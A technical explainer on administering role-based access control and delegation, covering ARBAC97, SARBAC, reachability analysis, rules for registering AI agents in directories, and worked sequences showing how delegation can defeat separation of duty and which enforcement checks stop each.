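Suppose the payment office has an Employee role at the bottom, Preparer and Approver above it, and Finance Manager at the top. The Finance Manager's scope contains all four roles. The Preparer's scope contains only Preparer, because Employee is also below Approver. If the office later adds a Treasurer role above Approver but neither above nor below Finance Manager, Approver and Employee automatically drop out of the Finance Manager's scope.

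In this basic form, administrators hold the permissions they administer, which suits payments poorly. Crampton and Loizou's full model, SARBAC, adds a relation that links separate administrative roles to the parts of the hierarchy they control. A Payments Administrator could then manage all four roles without being able to prepare or approve a payment. In both SARBAC and ARBAC97, she could still assign herself to one of those roles unless a rule forbids it.

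SARBAC needs three relations instead of ARBAC97's five, and its tests are simpler. ARBAC97 requires, for instance, that a new role have exactly one role directly above it and one directly below. Crampton and Loizou tried thirteen changes to the engineering hierarchy, all of which they considered reasonable. ARBAC97 allowed two of them and SARBAC allowed eleven. They also show that each role with an administrator has a unique lowest administrator, its "line manager". An organisation can require that only the line manager change the role, which makes it clear whom to ask about a bad assignment.

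The drawback is that SARBAC has no negative conditions. It can require a new Approver to be an Employee, but it can't exclude Preparers. Crampton and Loizou would express such rules in a separate language for separation-of-duty constraints. The omission may not matter much, since negative conditions are easy to get wrong.

### Reachability: what a sequence of permitted changes can do

Rules that look sensible one at a time can still let someone collect a forbidden combination of roles. Researchers call this a *reachability* problem: starting from the current assignments, does any sequence of permitted changes lead to the forbidden combination? Suppose the payment office has two rules:

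1. can_assign(Payments Administrator, Employee ∧ ¬Approver, {Preparer})
2. can_assign(Payments Administrator, Employee, {Approver})

Rule 1 is meant to keep the two roles apart, but a user can get both if the administrator assigns Preparer first. For example, if Dana is only an Employee, rule 1 lets the administrator make her a Preparer because she isn't an Approver. Rule 2 then lets the administrator make her an Approver because she is an Employee. In the opposite order, rule 1 would block the second assignment, so a tester who started with Approver would miss the problem.

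Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, in *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*, show how such a gap might arise. An organisation lets people become recruiters only if they aren't on the grievance committee. Somebody later adds a rule that puts directors on the committee so they can read its minutes. A director who is already a recruiter can now hold both roles.

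To repair the payment office's rules, the designer changes the condition in rule 2 to Employee ∧ ¬Preparer. Checking the repair means trying every rule from every combination of roles that Dana can reach:

| Dana's current roles | Make her a Preparer (rule 1) | Make her an Approver (rule 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Allowed | Allowed |
| Employee, Preparer | Already holds it | Refused |
| Employee, Approver | Refused | Already holds it |

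No sequence of role changes can now give her both Preparer and Approver at the same time. Revoking either role only returns her to the first row. This is still only static separation of duty, so she could prepare a payment, move from Preparer to Approver, and then approve it.

The table assumes that Dana starts with only the Employee role. If she collected both roles before the repair, she keeps them, so an auditor has to check existing memberships too. The table also assumes that there are no other rules. If a third rule let any Employee become Finance Manager, Dana would inherit both roles in one step.

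In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues generalize this repair by adding "not the other role" to every rule that assigns either role. The alternative is to declare the roles mutually exclusive and have the system test that constraint at every assignment. The constraint seems safer, because the author of a later rule can't forget to include it. It can also be stricter than the office expects. In Jha and colleagues' version, the test counts inherited roles, so nobody could become Finance Manager unless the office redesigned that role.

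Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues proved in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that the general reachability question is PSPACE-complete, so no known method answers it quickly for every set of rules. Many practical cases are still manageable. Jha and colleagues first discarded the rules that could not affect the answer, then used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach. On one randomly generated test with 100 roles and 250 rules, the model checker did not finish within 30 minutes, but it took less than a second after they had cut the rules to 20.

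Their method can also identify which administrators an organisation has to trust. The analyst assumes that certain administrators will behave properly and checks what the others could do. In their example, a bank has separate administrators for loan officers and cashiers, and no employee may hold both roles. Moving someone from one job to the other takes at least two administrators, because one has to remove the old role before another can assign the new one. The payment office could divide control of the Preparer and Approver roles in the same way.

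### Rules for registering agents

Registering an agent and giving it a role are administrative acts, just like adding an employee to the system and assigning them a job. ARBAC97 counts autonomous agents as possible users, but it leaves out the creation of users, which it treats as a central task for the organisation. That works for staff, who arrive through a hiring process. It is a serious gap for agents, which a user or another program can create in moments. The payment office's rules should cover at least the following:

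| What the rules must cover | A possible rule for the payment office |
|---|---|
| Who may create agents | The security officer, using approved templates |
| Whether software may create agents | An orchestrator may, but new agents start without roles |
| Which roles an agent may hold | Preparer, but never Approver, Finance Manager or an administrative role |
| Who may assign those roles | An administrator who does not own the agent |
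| Who may own the agent | A named person with no role that conflicts with the agent's |
| Who may change its owner or credentials | Only the administrator who assigns its roles |
| What happens when its owner leaves | The agent can receive no new roles until someone else takes over |

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in an organisation's directory, shows why the first two rows need attention. Administrators or developers set up a *blueprint*, a template from which they can create many agents. According to EntraDiff, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, one setting lets any user in the organisation create blueprints. Without it, only people with certain roles can. A blueprint's owner can also create agents from it without an administrator role if the application they use has the right permission. For blueprints that arrive through some of its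 managed products, Microsoft gives the blueprint's own software account the right to create agents. An auditor who lists only the human administrators will therefore miss some of the people and software accounts that can add agents.

Microsoft blocks agents from holding many highly privileged roles. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) gives Global Administrator as an example. These are roles for running the directory, however, and the payment office has to protect its own Approver role. It could give every agent a role called Agent at registration and change rule 2 to

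can_assign(Payments Administrator, Employee ∧ ¬Preparer ∧ ¬Agent, {Approver})

Leaving agents out of the Employee role would not be enough, because Preparer inherits from Employee and prerequisite conditions count inherited roles. An agent that becomes a Preparer therefore also meets the Employee condition in every other rule. The office must also make sure that no can_revoke rule covers the Agent role. Otherwise an administrator could remove that role from an agent and then make the agent an Approver.

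Agent ownership needs its own rule. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's *owner*, who manages its settings and credentials, from its *sponsor*, who answers for its purpose and decides whether the organisation still needs it. Every new agent must have a sponsor, but an owner is optional and can be another program. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including groups, although with that many it would be hard to say who is responsible.

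An agent's owner matters for separation of duty because anyone who can replace the agent's credentials may be able to sign in as the agent and use its roles. Making Paula the owner of an agent that approves payments is therefore much like making her an Approver. ARBAC97's prerequisite conditions would not catch this, because they test the agent's roles, not its owner's. The office needs to check the owner's roles when it assigns a role to the agent and when the owner changes. It also needs to account for one person owning two agents with conflicting roles.

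The office should also test what its administrators can actually do. Microsoft created an Agent ID Administrator role for managing agents, but Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that people with this role could take over software accounts unrelated to agents. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Reachability checks have to allow for agents that don't exist yet. Most methods assume a fixed set of users, but Ferrara and colleagues let any number join. The rules treat users with the same roles identically, so the analysis can count how many users have each combination of roles instead of tracking individuals. If the rules don't let anyone gain or lose an administrative role, the analysis only needs to follow one representative user.

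The analysis becomes much harder if administrators can also change who holds administrative roles. An agent might then make a second agent an administrator, and the second could give a forbidden role to a third. Yang, Gofman and colleagues, in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration*, tested an earlier algorithm for this case on a university's rules with 150 users. It failed to finish within six hours on four of eight queries. They developed faster methods, but the simplest course for the payment office is to give agents no administrative roles. An orchestrator without the power to assign roles can still create sub-agents and delegate permissions to them under the office's delegation rules.

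## Testing whether delegation lets people get round separation of duty

Reachability analysis shows what administrators can do with the roles they control. Delegation gives ordinary users a similar power, which they can use between the steps of a task. A designer therefore has to test delegation rules together with revocation and the task's steps to find out whether the rules are safe. Four published sequences are a good place to start. Each gets past a different kind of check, and an auditor can try any of them with two user accounts on a test copy of a real system.

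### One person collects every right

Schaad simulated his cheque office in Prolog, a programming language in which one states facts and rules and then queries them. Andreas is the supervisor, who signs cheques. Jonathan is both the accountant, who prepares them, and a clerk, who dispatches them. James is another clerk. The accountant role is mutually exclusive with each of the other two, but one person may be both supervisor and clerk. As the simulation progressed, Schaad queried the program to find which separation rules the office had broken.

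| Step | What happens | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The office opens with Jonathan as accountant and clerk | Static separation fails, and the office relaxes it because it is short of staff |
| 2 | Everyone activates all their roles | Simple dynamic separation fails for Jonathan, and the office relaxes that too |
| 3 | Jonathan prepares a supplier's cheque, Andreas signs it and James dispatches it | No new conflict |
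| 4 | Jonathan prepares a customer's refund cheque and later dispatches it himself | Object-based separation fails |
| 5 | Andreas delegates the supervisor role to Jonathan | Operational separation fails, because Jonathan can now prepare, sign and dispatch |

With the starting roles, ordinary work could not have broken the operational rule, but a single delegation did. The delegation rule in Schaad's program checks only that Andreas is an original supervisor and that Jonathan is not. It then adds Jonathan to the role, and the conflict is detected only when somebody runs the query. If an office ran such a query every night, Jonathan would have up to a day to issue a cheque to himself.

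In this sequence, Jonathan accumulates enough permissions through delegation to commit the fraud alone, so he and Andreas need not collude. Andreas may have delegated to him honestly, for example because he had flu.

The query would also miss a permission to sign that Jonathan got through one of PBDM's temporary roles, unless somebody had declared that role mutually exclusive. It counts only the permissions he gets through mutually exclusive roles. An auditor should count all of a person's permissions, however the person got them.

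Accumulation can also happen in stages. Kong and Li (2007), in *Research on RBAC-based Separation of Duty Constraints*, rework the cheque office so that Alice, Bob and Carol start with one role each, as supervisor, accountant and clerk. All three roles are mutually exclusive, and static separation holds. Kong and Li then follow which form of separation of duty the office still has after each event:

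| Event | Strongest form still in force |
|---|---|
| Carol permanently delegates the clerk role to Bob | Simple dynamic: Bob holds two exclusive roles but may not activate both at once |
| Alice temporarily delegates the supervisor role to Bob | Operational, applied to active roles: Bob may not activate a set of roles that covers the whole task |
| Bob activates all three roles | History-based: Bob may not carry out every step on the same cheque |

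Carol and Alice can each delegate a role to Bob without knowing about the other's delegation, so each can believe that he has only one extra role. When Alice cancels her delegation, at most her own role returns to its original state, although Kong and Li write that the whole system does. Carol's delegation is permanent, and cancelling a role does not bring back a cheque that Bob has already posted.

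### One person swaps rights between steps

Two years after the simulation, Schaad's *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles* (2003) used Alloy to explore whether a series of accesses, delegations and revocations could break a separation rule. Alloy is a specification language with a tool that searches for sequences of states matching a description.

The rule he tested refuses an action if, at that moment, the person holds every right in a critical set. The payment office could apply it to Dana, who has both the right to prepare payments and the right to approve them. As long as she has both, the system refuses to let her use either. But she can transfer rights to Tom:

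| Step | Operation | Dana's rights afterwards | What the system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana transfers the right to approve to Tom | Prepare | Nothing, because the rule covers only actions on payments |
| 2 | Dana prepares payment 417 | Prepare | She holds one of the two rights, so it allows the action |
| 3 | Dana revokes the transfer | Prepare, approve | Nothing |
| 4 | Dana transfers the right to prepare to Tom | Approve | Nothing |
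| 5 | Dana approves payment 417 | Approve | She holds one of the two rights, so it allows the action |

Dana has now prepared and approved the same payment. Each check was correct about the rights she held at the time, but the system kept no record of what she had done with rights she had held earlier. She doesn't need an accomplice, because Tom never uses the rights and may not notice that he had them unless the system asks him to accept them.

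The trick works only if Dana can transfer the right to approve. If she could only grant it, she would keep it, and the system would refuse her at step 2. The trick also depends on how she holds her rights. In Schaad's model, someone who delegates a right that comes from a role always keeps it, because removing it from the role would take it away from everyone else in that role. The danger is therefore greatest in systems that let people transfer individual rights or that suspend a delegator's membership of a role.

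Schaad's original rule stops the sequence because it forbids anyone to hold the complete critical set at any time, so Dana could not have both rights to begin with. The rule also blocks honest delegations. In another of his runs, a colleague who already has three of four critical rights cannot receive the fourth, whatever the reason for the delegation.

A record of who performed each step would also have stopped Dana. Wang and colleagues point out that most workflow systems, which guide a task through its steps, keep such a record. A plain RBAC system that looks up only current role memberships doesn't keep one.

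Checks that run only when somebody receives a role have a similar weakness. Suppose the office's delegation rule bars Preparers from receiving the Approver role. Paula transfers the Preparer role to Tom, receives the Approver role from Arthur, and then takes the Preparer role back. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, revoking a transfer restores the delegator's role without checking any conditions, so Paula ends up with both roles. Testers tend to concentrate on delegating roles, but they should also test revoking those delegations.

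### Two people pool their roles

The next two sequences come from Wang and colleagues, and both involve two people working together. In the first, an institution requires a single person who belongs to two roles, r₁ and r₂, to complete the whole of a sensitive task. The first step needs r₁ and the second needs r₂. Alice has r₁ and Bob has r₂.

1. Alice or Bob tries to complete the task alone. The system refuses, because each of them has the role for only one of the two steps.
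2. Alice delegates r₁ to Bob, by grant or by transfer. The system now lists Bob under both roles.
3. Bob carries out the first step. The system finds r₁ among his roles and records him as the performer.
4. Bob carries out the second step. The system finds r₂ among his roles and confirms that the same person performed both steps, as the rule requires.

Like Jonathan, Bob ends up with more roles than he should have, but his roles satisfy a rule instead of breaking one. The institution wanted someone it had chosen for both roles, and instead two half-qualified people pooled their roles. A query could detect Jonathan's violation, but a program that looks only for broken constraints would find nothing wrong with Bob's roles.

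Wang and colleagues treat this as collusion. Alice does have to take part by delegating, but she need not have a bad motive. She might have lent Bob the role for some other job.

### One right, used twice

The second sequence is closer to the payment office. At a company, one member of the Treasurer role must prepare each cheque and a different member must approve it. To cope with illness, the company lets a Treasurer transfer the role to a Clerk. It doesn't allow grants, so the number of Treasurers never rises. Alice, a Treasurer, and Bob, a Clerk, want to pay themselves.

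| Step | Operation | Which of the two is a Treasurer | What the system checks or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice transfers the Treasurer role to Bob | Bob | Alice is a Treasurer and Bob is a Clerk, so the rules allow it |
| 2 | Bob prepares a cheque for Alice | Bob | Bob is a Treasurer; it records him as the preparer |
| 3 | Alice revokes the transfer | Alice | Alice made the transfer, so she may revoke it |
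| 4 | Alice approves the cheque | Alice | Alice is a Treasurer, and the recorded preparer is somebody else |

This system has a complete and accurate history, unlike the one Dana got round. Bob prepared the cheque and Alice approved it, but both used Alice's membership of the Treasurer role. Only one Treasurer looked at the cheque, although the company wanted two to look at every cheque.

Allowing only transfers gives less protection than it seems to, because it stops Alice and Bob from being Treasurers at the same time, but the two steps happen at different times. Grants would make the fraud slightly easier, since Alice would keep her role throughout and could skip step 3.

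This sequence does need collusion, at least as Wang and colleagues describe it, because Bob has to prepare a cheque he knows is false. But the collusion is easier to arrange than the company intended. Its rule was supposed to make a dishonest Treasurer find a second dishonest Treasurer, but now any Clerk will do, and so might an AI agent if the rules let one receive the role.

### When is delegation secure?

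A system could resist all four examples and still be vulnerable to a fifth, so Wang and colleagues propose a general definition. A system is secure with respect to delegation if no group of users can delegate among themselves to complete a task that they could not complete without delegation.

To write this formally, they use the predicate can_complete(t, G, D, γ). It is true if the users in group G can together complete task t, starting from the current assignments γ, when only the users in D may delegate. The system is secure if, for every task t and every group G,

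can_complete(t, G, G, γ) ⇒ can_complete(t, G, ∅, γ)

Members of the group can delegate on the left-hand side, but nobody can on the right-hand side. If the left-hand side is ever true when the right-hand side is false, delegation has given the group extra power.

The definition is based on the purpose of delegation. When Arthur delegates to Nadia, she acts on his behalf, so she should be able to do no more than the two of them could have done together beforehand. Arthur gains nothing by giving a right away, so the pair should be no more powerful afterwards. The same reasoning applies to larger groups.

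The definition lets a group that includes Nadia but not Arthur gain new powers, as it must, since a delegation that gave nobody any new power would be useless. Before Arthur fell ill, Nadia and Paula could not issue a payment, because neither was an Approver. Once Nadia has his role, they can. Arthur, Nadia and Paula could already issue payments as a group of three, so that group has gained nothing. But Nadia and Paula now have an opportunity for fraud that they didn't have before. Arthur's judgement and the rules on who may receive his role have to limit that risk, because the definition does not.

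Applying the definition to the four sequences gives a result that may be surprising:

| Sequence | Group | Can they complete the task without delegation? | Can they complete it with delegation? | Does delegation add power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Andreas and Jonathan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swapping rights | Dana and Tom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pooling roles | Alice and Bob | No | Yes | Yes |
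| One right used twice | Alice and Bob | No | Yes | Yes |

Schaad's cheque office passes this test. If it lets Jonathan handle the same cheque twice, as he did with the customer's refund, he can prepare a cheque, have Andreas sign it, and dispatch it. The two could already issue cheques together without the delegation, so by this definition the delegation changes nothing important. But it lets Jonathan issue a cheque without anyone else looking at it.

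### Playing the adversary

For tasks made up of steps, Wang and colleagues turn their definition into a game with one player, the adversary, who tries to find a group that profits from delegation. It works well as a test procedure:

1. *Choose a target.* The adversary picks a task and a group that cannot complete it without delegation. If no such pair exists, the adversary loses at once.
2. *Delegate.* At the start of each round, the adversary makes any number of delegations and revocations within the group, as long as the system's rules allow them.
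3. *Act.* The adversary picks a step whose earlier steps are complete, and a member of the group to perform it. If that person has no right to perform the step, the adversary loses. Otherwise the pair goes on a list of past actions.
4. *Repeat or finish.* If any steps remain, another round begins. If none do, the adversary wins provided that the list violates no constraint.

The system is secure if the adversary can never win, however well they play.

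In the Treasurer example, the adversary chooses the cheque task and the group of Alice and Bob. The two steps can be assigned to them in four ways. In three of them, Bob performs at least one step, but as a Clerk he isn't authorised to perform either. In the fourth, Alice performs both, which breaks the rule that the performers must differ. The group therefore cannot complete the task without delegation, so the game can begin.

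| Round | Delegation or revocation | Step performed | List of past actions | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Empty | Prepare, approve |
| 1 | Alice transfers the Treasurer role to Bob | Bob prepares the cheque | Bob prepared | Approve |
| 2 | Alice revokes the transfer | Alice approves the cheque | Bob prepared, Alice approved | None |

The list contains two different names, so it satisfies the constraint. The adversary wins and the system is insecure.

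The adversary must be able to change the delegations between rounds. If they had to make them all before the first step, this attack would fail, because Alice would have no role after the transfer and Bob would have to do both steps himself. A test that sets up delegations and then runs the whole task can therefore easily miss the problem.

The game keeps a list of past actions, but the real system may not. If the adversary plays Dana's sequence by the standard rules, her name appears next to both steps and she loses. The same sequence could still succeed in an office whose software keeps no such list, so a tester should replace the final check with whatever the real system does. For the payment office, this means testing at each action whether the performer holds both rights. Dana and Tom then win. They qualify as a target because the system refuses everything Dana attempts while she has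 both rights, and Tom has neither right. Tom must be in the group even though he never handles a payment, since the game allows delegations only between members.

One run that gets round separation of duty is enough to show that a system is insecure, but to show that it is secure, a tester has to rule out every group and every sequence, which requires software for anything but a small office. Starting with small groups makes sense because each of the four sequences involves only two people, and an office of 20 has only 190 pairs.

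### What the definition leaves out

The definition covers only whether delegation makes things worse. If the payment office's Finance Manager can already prepare and approve the same payment, delegation adds nothing to that person's power. An office with no separation of duty would therefore pass. Before testing delegation, an auditor has to confirm that the original assignments and constraints do what the office wants.

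Wang and colleagues also assume that no delegations are in force when the test starts, but a live system will usually have some. If an auditor starts from today's role memberships, the role that Nadia borrowed from Arthur looks like her own, and everything she can do with it becomes part of the baseline. The auditor should first remove the existing delegations from the test copy and return any transferred roles to their owners.

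Their model has no onward delegation, although they expect the idea to carry over to models that have it. A tester can let the adversary delegate onwards too, but the group must include everyone in the chain. Suppose Arthur delegates to Nadia and she delegates to Tom. If the tester leaves Arthur out of the group, his role counts as outside help, and the game doesn't cover the case where he takes part in the fraud.

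Delegation can also remove power, which the definition doesn't cover. Suppose Paula is the office's only Preparer and Arthur its only Approver, and Arthur transfers his role to Paula. If two different people must handle each payment, no payment can now go through. According to *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017), Crampton and Khambhammettu developed algorithms that grant a delegation request only if people can still complete the task afterwards. An office that adopts both tests would refuse delegations that give a group too much power and delegations that stop its work.

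The most serious omission is the one that Schaad's cheque office exposed, and Wang and colleagues give an example of it. A bank task has two steps, and the rights used for them must come from different people. Alice can perform the first step and Bob the second. Alice becomes too busy, so she delegates her role to Bob. He then performs both steps, the first with her right and the second with his own. Wang and colleagues count this as secure, because Alice and Bob could have completed the task together without delegation, and because Alice took part by letting Bob act for her.

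That participation does little to prevent fraud, because Alice may have delegated her role for the week without ever seeing the transaction. Separation of duty is supposed to force Bob to find an accomplice, but here he doesn't need one. Wang and colleagues offer a stricter constraint that would stop him, but their definition doesn't require it.

A second test is to find the smallest number of people who can complete the task under any combination of delegations that the rules allow. If the policy requires at least two and the answer is one, the office has lost its separation of duty, even if no group has gained any power. Jonathan and Bob both fail this test. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures AI agent systems in much the same way, by finding the smallest sets of participants that can bring about an outcome. It finds that delegated agents can become extra holders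 of an authority without raising the number of participants who must act together.

The two tests can disagree about the same delegation because the definition depends on whose rights a group has used, while the count depends on who did the work. Bob used two people's rights but did all the work himself.

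## Choosing when the constraint is checked and against whom

An ordinary workflow system would have stopped Bob at the bank, because it compares the people who perform the two steps and Bob performed both. The same comparison failed in the Treasurer sequence, where different people performed the two steps but both used Alice's membership of a single role. A designer therefore has to decide when the system makes the comparison, and whether it compares the people who perform the steps or the sources of the authority they use. Wang and colleagues describe three times for the check: when somebody delegates, when the task is complete, and at each step.

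### When somebody delegates

RDM2000 checks for conflicts at the moment of delegation. Zhang and colleagues use what they call an *integrity rule*:

error(u, r, u′, r′) ← conflicting(r′, r″) & in(u′, r″)

The left-hand side describes a proposed delegation, in which user u, acting in role r, delegates role r′ to user u′. If u′ already belongs to a role r″ that conflicts with r′, the system refuses, even if a can_delegate rule would allow it. Suppose the police department doesn't let a participant officer on Project 1 also be a community service officer. Deloris, who leads the project, then can't make Kevin a participant officer, because he is a community service officer. Under a similar rule, if the department declares two officers incompatible, neither can receive a role that the other already holds.

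Wang and colleagues put their tests into the delegation rules themselves. A rule can_grant(c, r) or can_transfer(c, r) sets a condition c on the delegator of role r, and can_receive(c, r) sets a condition on the delegatee. The payment office would need at least two such conditions:

- can_receive(¬Preparer, Approver)
- can_receive(¬Approver, Preparer)

This approach is called *static enforcement*. Its security depends only on the rules, so an analyst can verify it before anyone uses the system. An office that already supports delegation can adopt it just by editing its rules, without changing its software.

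Delegation between two roles can be safe in one direction and unsafe in the other. *Access Control Policy Management* (Wang, 2009), the lead author's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a task with three steps. Alice and Bob both hold the role for the first two steps, which different people must perform, and Carl holds the role for the third. If Carl can receive Alice's role, Alice can perform the first step and delegate to him, and he can perform the other two. They would then complete a task that should also have required Bob, so the rules must prevent Carl from receiving that role. Carl can safely delegate his own role to Alice or Bob, because the first two steps would still need both of them. Declaring the two roles mutually exclusive would also block this safe delegation.

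Even well-chosen rules block some harmless delegations, because they depend on what the delegatee could do with a role rather than what the delegatee actually does. Suppose the Approver role also covers staff expense claims, which Paula never prepares. If Arthur tries to delegate the role to her so that she can approve a week's claims, the system refuses because the role would also let her approve payments she prepared.

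The problem is worse at the Treasurer company because both steps need the same role, so there is no pair of conflicting roles to test. The only static rule that would stop Alice and Bob is a ban on Clerks receiving the Treasurer role at all, but the company introduced delegation so that Clerks could cover for sick Treasurers.

Static enforcement also fails if the rules are incomplete. RDM2000 gives a delegated role the same permissions as an assigned one, so if the integrity rule omits a conflict, the later permission check won't detect it. Zhang and colleagues provide no function for writing rules that looks up what a person has already done to a particular payment, and they leave a full treatment of constraints to future work. A new task can also make existing rules unsafe. If the office introduces a refund that needs one step from a Preparer and one from a Supplier Clerk, it has to reconsider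 every rule about who may receive either role.

A check at delegation is still worth having for roles that nobody should ever combine. It stops a bad delegation before anyone can use it, and the delegator learns of the problem immediately.

### When the task is complete

The system can instead let people delegate fairly freely and examine each task after the last step. Wang and colleagues call this *dynamic enforcement*. It works as follows:

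1. Before anyone delegates, the system saves a record of who holds which role.
2. Whenever somebody performs a step, the system adds that person to a list for the task. If the performer needed a delegated right, it adds the source too.
3. After the last step, the system tests whether the people on the list could have completed the task with their saved roles and no delegation. If they could, it confirms the result. Otherwise it cancels the result and undoes the work.

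The test in step 3 is an example of the *workflow satisfaction problem*, also called workflow satisfiability. The problem is to decide whether every step of a task can be assigned to an authorised member of a group, given the members' roles, without breaking any of the task's constraints.

Suppose the payment office makes releasing the money a third step, and requires different people to approve and release each payment. Paula is a Preparer, Arthur is both an Approver and a Releaser, and Nadia is a Releaser. Paula prepares payment 417 and Arthur approves it. He then delegates the Releaser role to Paula, who releases the money.

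A comparison of performers finds nothing wrong, because Arthur approved the payment and Paula released it. But the list contains only Paula and Arthur, and the test gives a different answer for them than it would if Paula had received the role from Nadia:

| Step | Original holders of the role | If Paula used Arthur's right | If Paula used Nadia's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Paula | Paula | Paula |
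| Approve | Arthur | Arthur | Arthur |
| Release | Arthur, Nadia | Arthur | Nadia |
| Result | | Arthur would have to approve and release, so the system cancels the payment | Different people approve and release, so the system confirms the payment |

Paula and Arthur together hold every right the task needs, but they still can't complete it without delegation. The system therefore has to look for an assignment of people to steps, not just add up the group's permissions.

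Wang proves that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every workflow. The simplest method, according to *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015), tries all n^k ways to assign k steps to n people. Most workflows are short, though. The purchase order in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* (2021) has six steps, and each step adds at most two people to the list. With at most 12 people, a computer would have to try at most 12⁶, or about three million, assignments.

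Dynamic enforcement is less restrictive than static enforcement. Paula could approve expense claims with Arthur's role, and the system would stop her only if she misused the role on a payment. The office can also keep its workflow software and add a module that records the participants and runs the final test.

The drawback is that the test comes after the work. An office can cancel a payment record, but it may not be able to recover money that has left the bank. Running the test just before the first irreversible step would be safer, as long as the list already includes the person about to perform that step. The office also has to update the saved roles whenever an administrator makes a real change, or the test will reject honest work by a newly appointed Approver.

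A less obvious drawback is that an innocent participant can make a fraud pass. Suppose a Treasurer must also dispatch each cheque. Bob prepares a cheque and Alice approves it, both using Alice's membership, and then Carol, another Treasurer, dispatches it. The list now contains Alice, Bob and Carol. The system confirms the result because these three could have completed the task properly, with Alice preparing the cheque and Carol approving it, even though Carol only dispatched it.

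### At each step, against the source

*Source-based enforcement*, the method that Wang and colleagues prefer, would catch this fraud when Alice tries to approve the cheque. Anyone who wants to perform a step must name the role they are using and its source. The system then makes three checks:

1. The performer either holds the role personally and has named themselves as the source, or has received the role from the person they named.
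2. The role has permission to perform the step.
3. The step breaks no constraint.

If the step goes ahead, the system records both the performer and the source for use in later checks.

There are two ways to do the third check. Suppose a constraint links two steps, with performers p₁ and p₂ and sources o₁ and o₂. The constraint requires a relation ρ to hold between people, such as "is a different person from".

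- A *Type-1 constraint* applies only to the sources: (o₁, o₂) ∈ ρ.
- A *Type-2 constraint* applies to all four pairings: (p₁, p₂), (p₁, o₂), (o₁, p₂) and (o₁, o₂) must all be in ρ.

The company in the Treasurer sequence and the bank both require two different people. At the company, Bob prepares the cheque and Alice approves it, but both use Alice's rights. At the bank, Bob performs both steps, using Alice's right for the first and his own for the second.

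| Pairing | Treasurer sequence | Bank task |
|---|---|---|
| Performer and performer | Bob, Alice: different | Bob, Bob: same |
| First performer and second source | Bob, Alice: different | Bob, Bob: same |
| First source and second performer | Alice, Alice: same | Alice, Bob: different |
| Source and source | Alice, Alice: same | Alice, Bob: different |
| Result under Type-1 | Refused | Allowed |
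| Result under Type-2 | Refused | Refused |

An ordinary workflow system makes only the comparison in the first row, and Type-1 makes only the comparison in the fourth. A bank that replaced its ordinary check with a Type-1 constraint would stop two people from using one right twice, but it would newly allow one person to do both steps with two people's rights, whereas a Type-2 constraint would stop both.

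The two middle rows matter when the same person is a performer in one step and a source in the other. Suppose Alice delegates the Preparer role to Bob, who prepares a payment, and Carol delegates the Approver role to Alice, who approves it. The performers are Bob and Alice, and the sources are Alice and Carol, so comparing the two performers or the two sources finds no conflict. But Alice has approved a payment that Bob prepared on her behalf. Only the comparison between the first source and the second performer detects this.

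A constraint can also require a relation between users other than being different people. In one of the paper's examples, two accountants who handle the same task must have no conflict of interest. Alice performs the first step with her own role, and Carl performs the second with a role he received from Bob. Under Type-1, the system compares Bob with Alice because Carl is acting on Bob's behalf, so the check could pass even if Carl were married to Alice. Under Type-2, neither Bob nor Carl may have a conflict of interest with her. Wang's thesis justifies such rules on the grounds that close relatives can collude more easily than strangers.

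### Why the source check is secure

Source-based enforcement satisfies Wang and colleagues' definition of security, in which no group can gain power by delegating among its own members. Wang's thesis proves this by contradiction, starting from the assumption that all constraints are Type-1 and that an adversary has won the delegation game by completing a task with a group that could not have completed it without delegation.

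Take the adversary's list of who performed each step, and replace every performer with the source of the right they used. The new list has three properties:

- Everyone on it belongs to the group, because the adversary can delegate only within the group.
- Everyone on it could perform their step at the start. Someone who used their own role already held it then. Someone who delegated a role must also have held it then, because the model doesn't let people delegate roles they have received.
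- It breaks no constraint, because the system compared exactly these people when it checked each step.

The new list therefore lets the group complete the task without delegation. That contradicts the choice of group, so the adversary cannot have won. Type-2 constraints include the Type-1 comparison, so a system that uses them is also secure.

The check adds almost no work to each step, but building it requires the office to change its workflow software to collect and store a source. Static and dynamic enforcement don't require that change.

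### Should one person be able to do both steps?

The proof shows that Type-1 meets the definition, but the definition allows one person to do all the work, as Bob did at the bank. The risk grows if people can receive a role they already hold. Suppose Dana and Carol are both Treasurers, and Carol delegates her membership to Dana before going on holiday. Dana can prepare a cheque as herself and approve it as Carol. A Type-1 constraint compares Dana with Carol, so it allows the cheque.

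Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Type-2 is stronger but defend Type-1 partly because it is more flexible. Their example is a task whose two steps must be performed by the same person. Alice performs the first step and then has to leave. With a Type-1 constraint, she can delegate her role to Bob, who finishes the task on her behalf. With Type-2, all four pairings must match, so nobody can use a delegated right for either step and the task has to wait until Alice returns. Wang's thesis adds that same-person constraints must be Type-1 for work to continue when people are absent.

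This is a good argument for using Type-1 with same-person rules, but it is much weaker for separation of duty. Under a different-person rule, Type-2 still allows delegation to anyone who has no part in the other step. Arthur can delegate the Approver role to Nadia, and she can approve any payment unless she or Arthur prepared it or was the source for it. The office loses flexibility only when it has too few people to keep the steps apart. If Paula and Arthur are the only employees and Arthur falls ill, Type-2 stops all payments, whereas Type-1 lets Paula make them alone. An office might accept that for small bills, but it should record it as an exception to separation of duty.

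The four sequences from the earlier tests show how the checks compare, assuming that the system has a constraint between the relevant steps and that people name their sources honestly:

| Sequence | Integrity rule at delegation | Performers only, at each step | Test after the last step | Type-1 | Type-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person collects every right | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
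| One person swaps rights between steps | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Two people pool their roles | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
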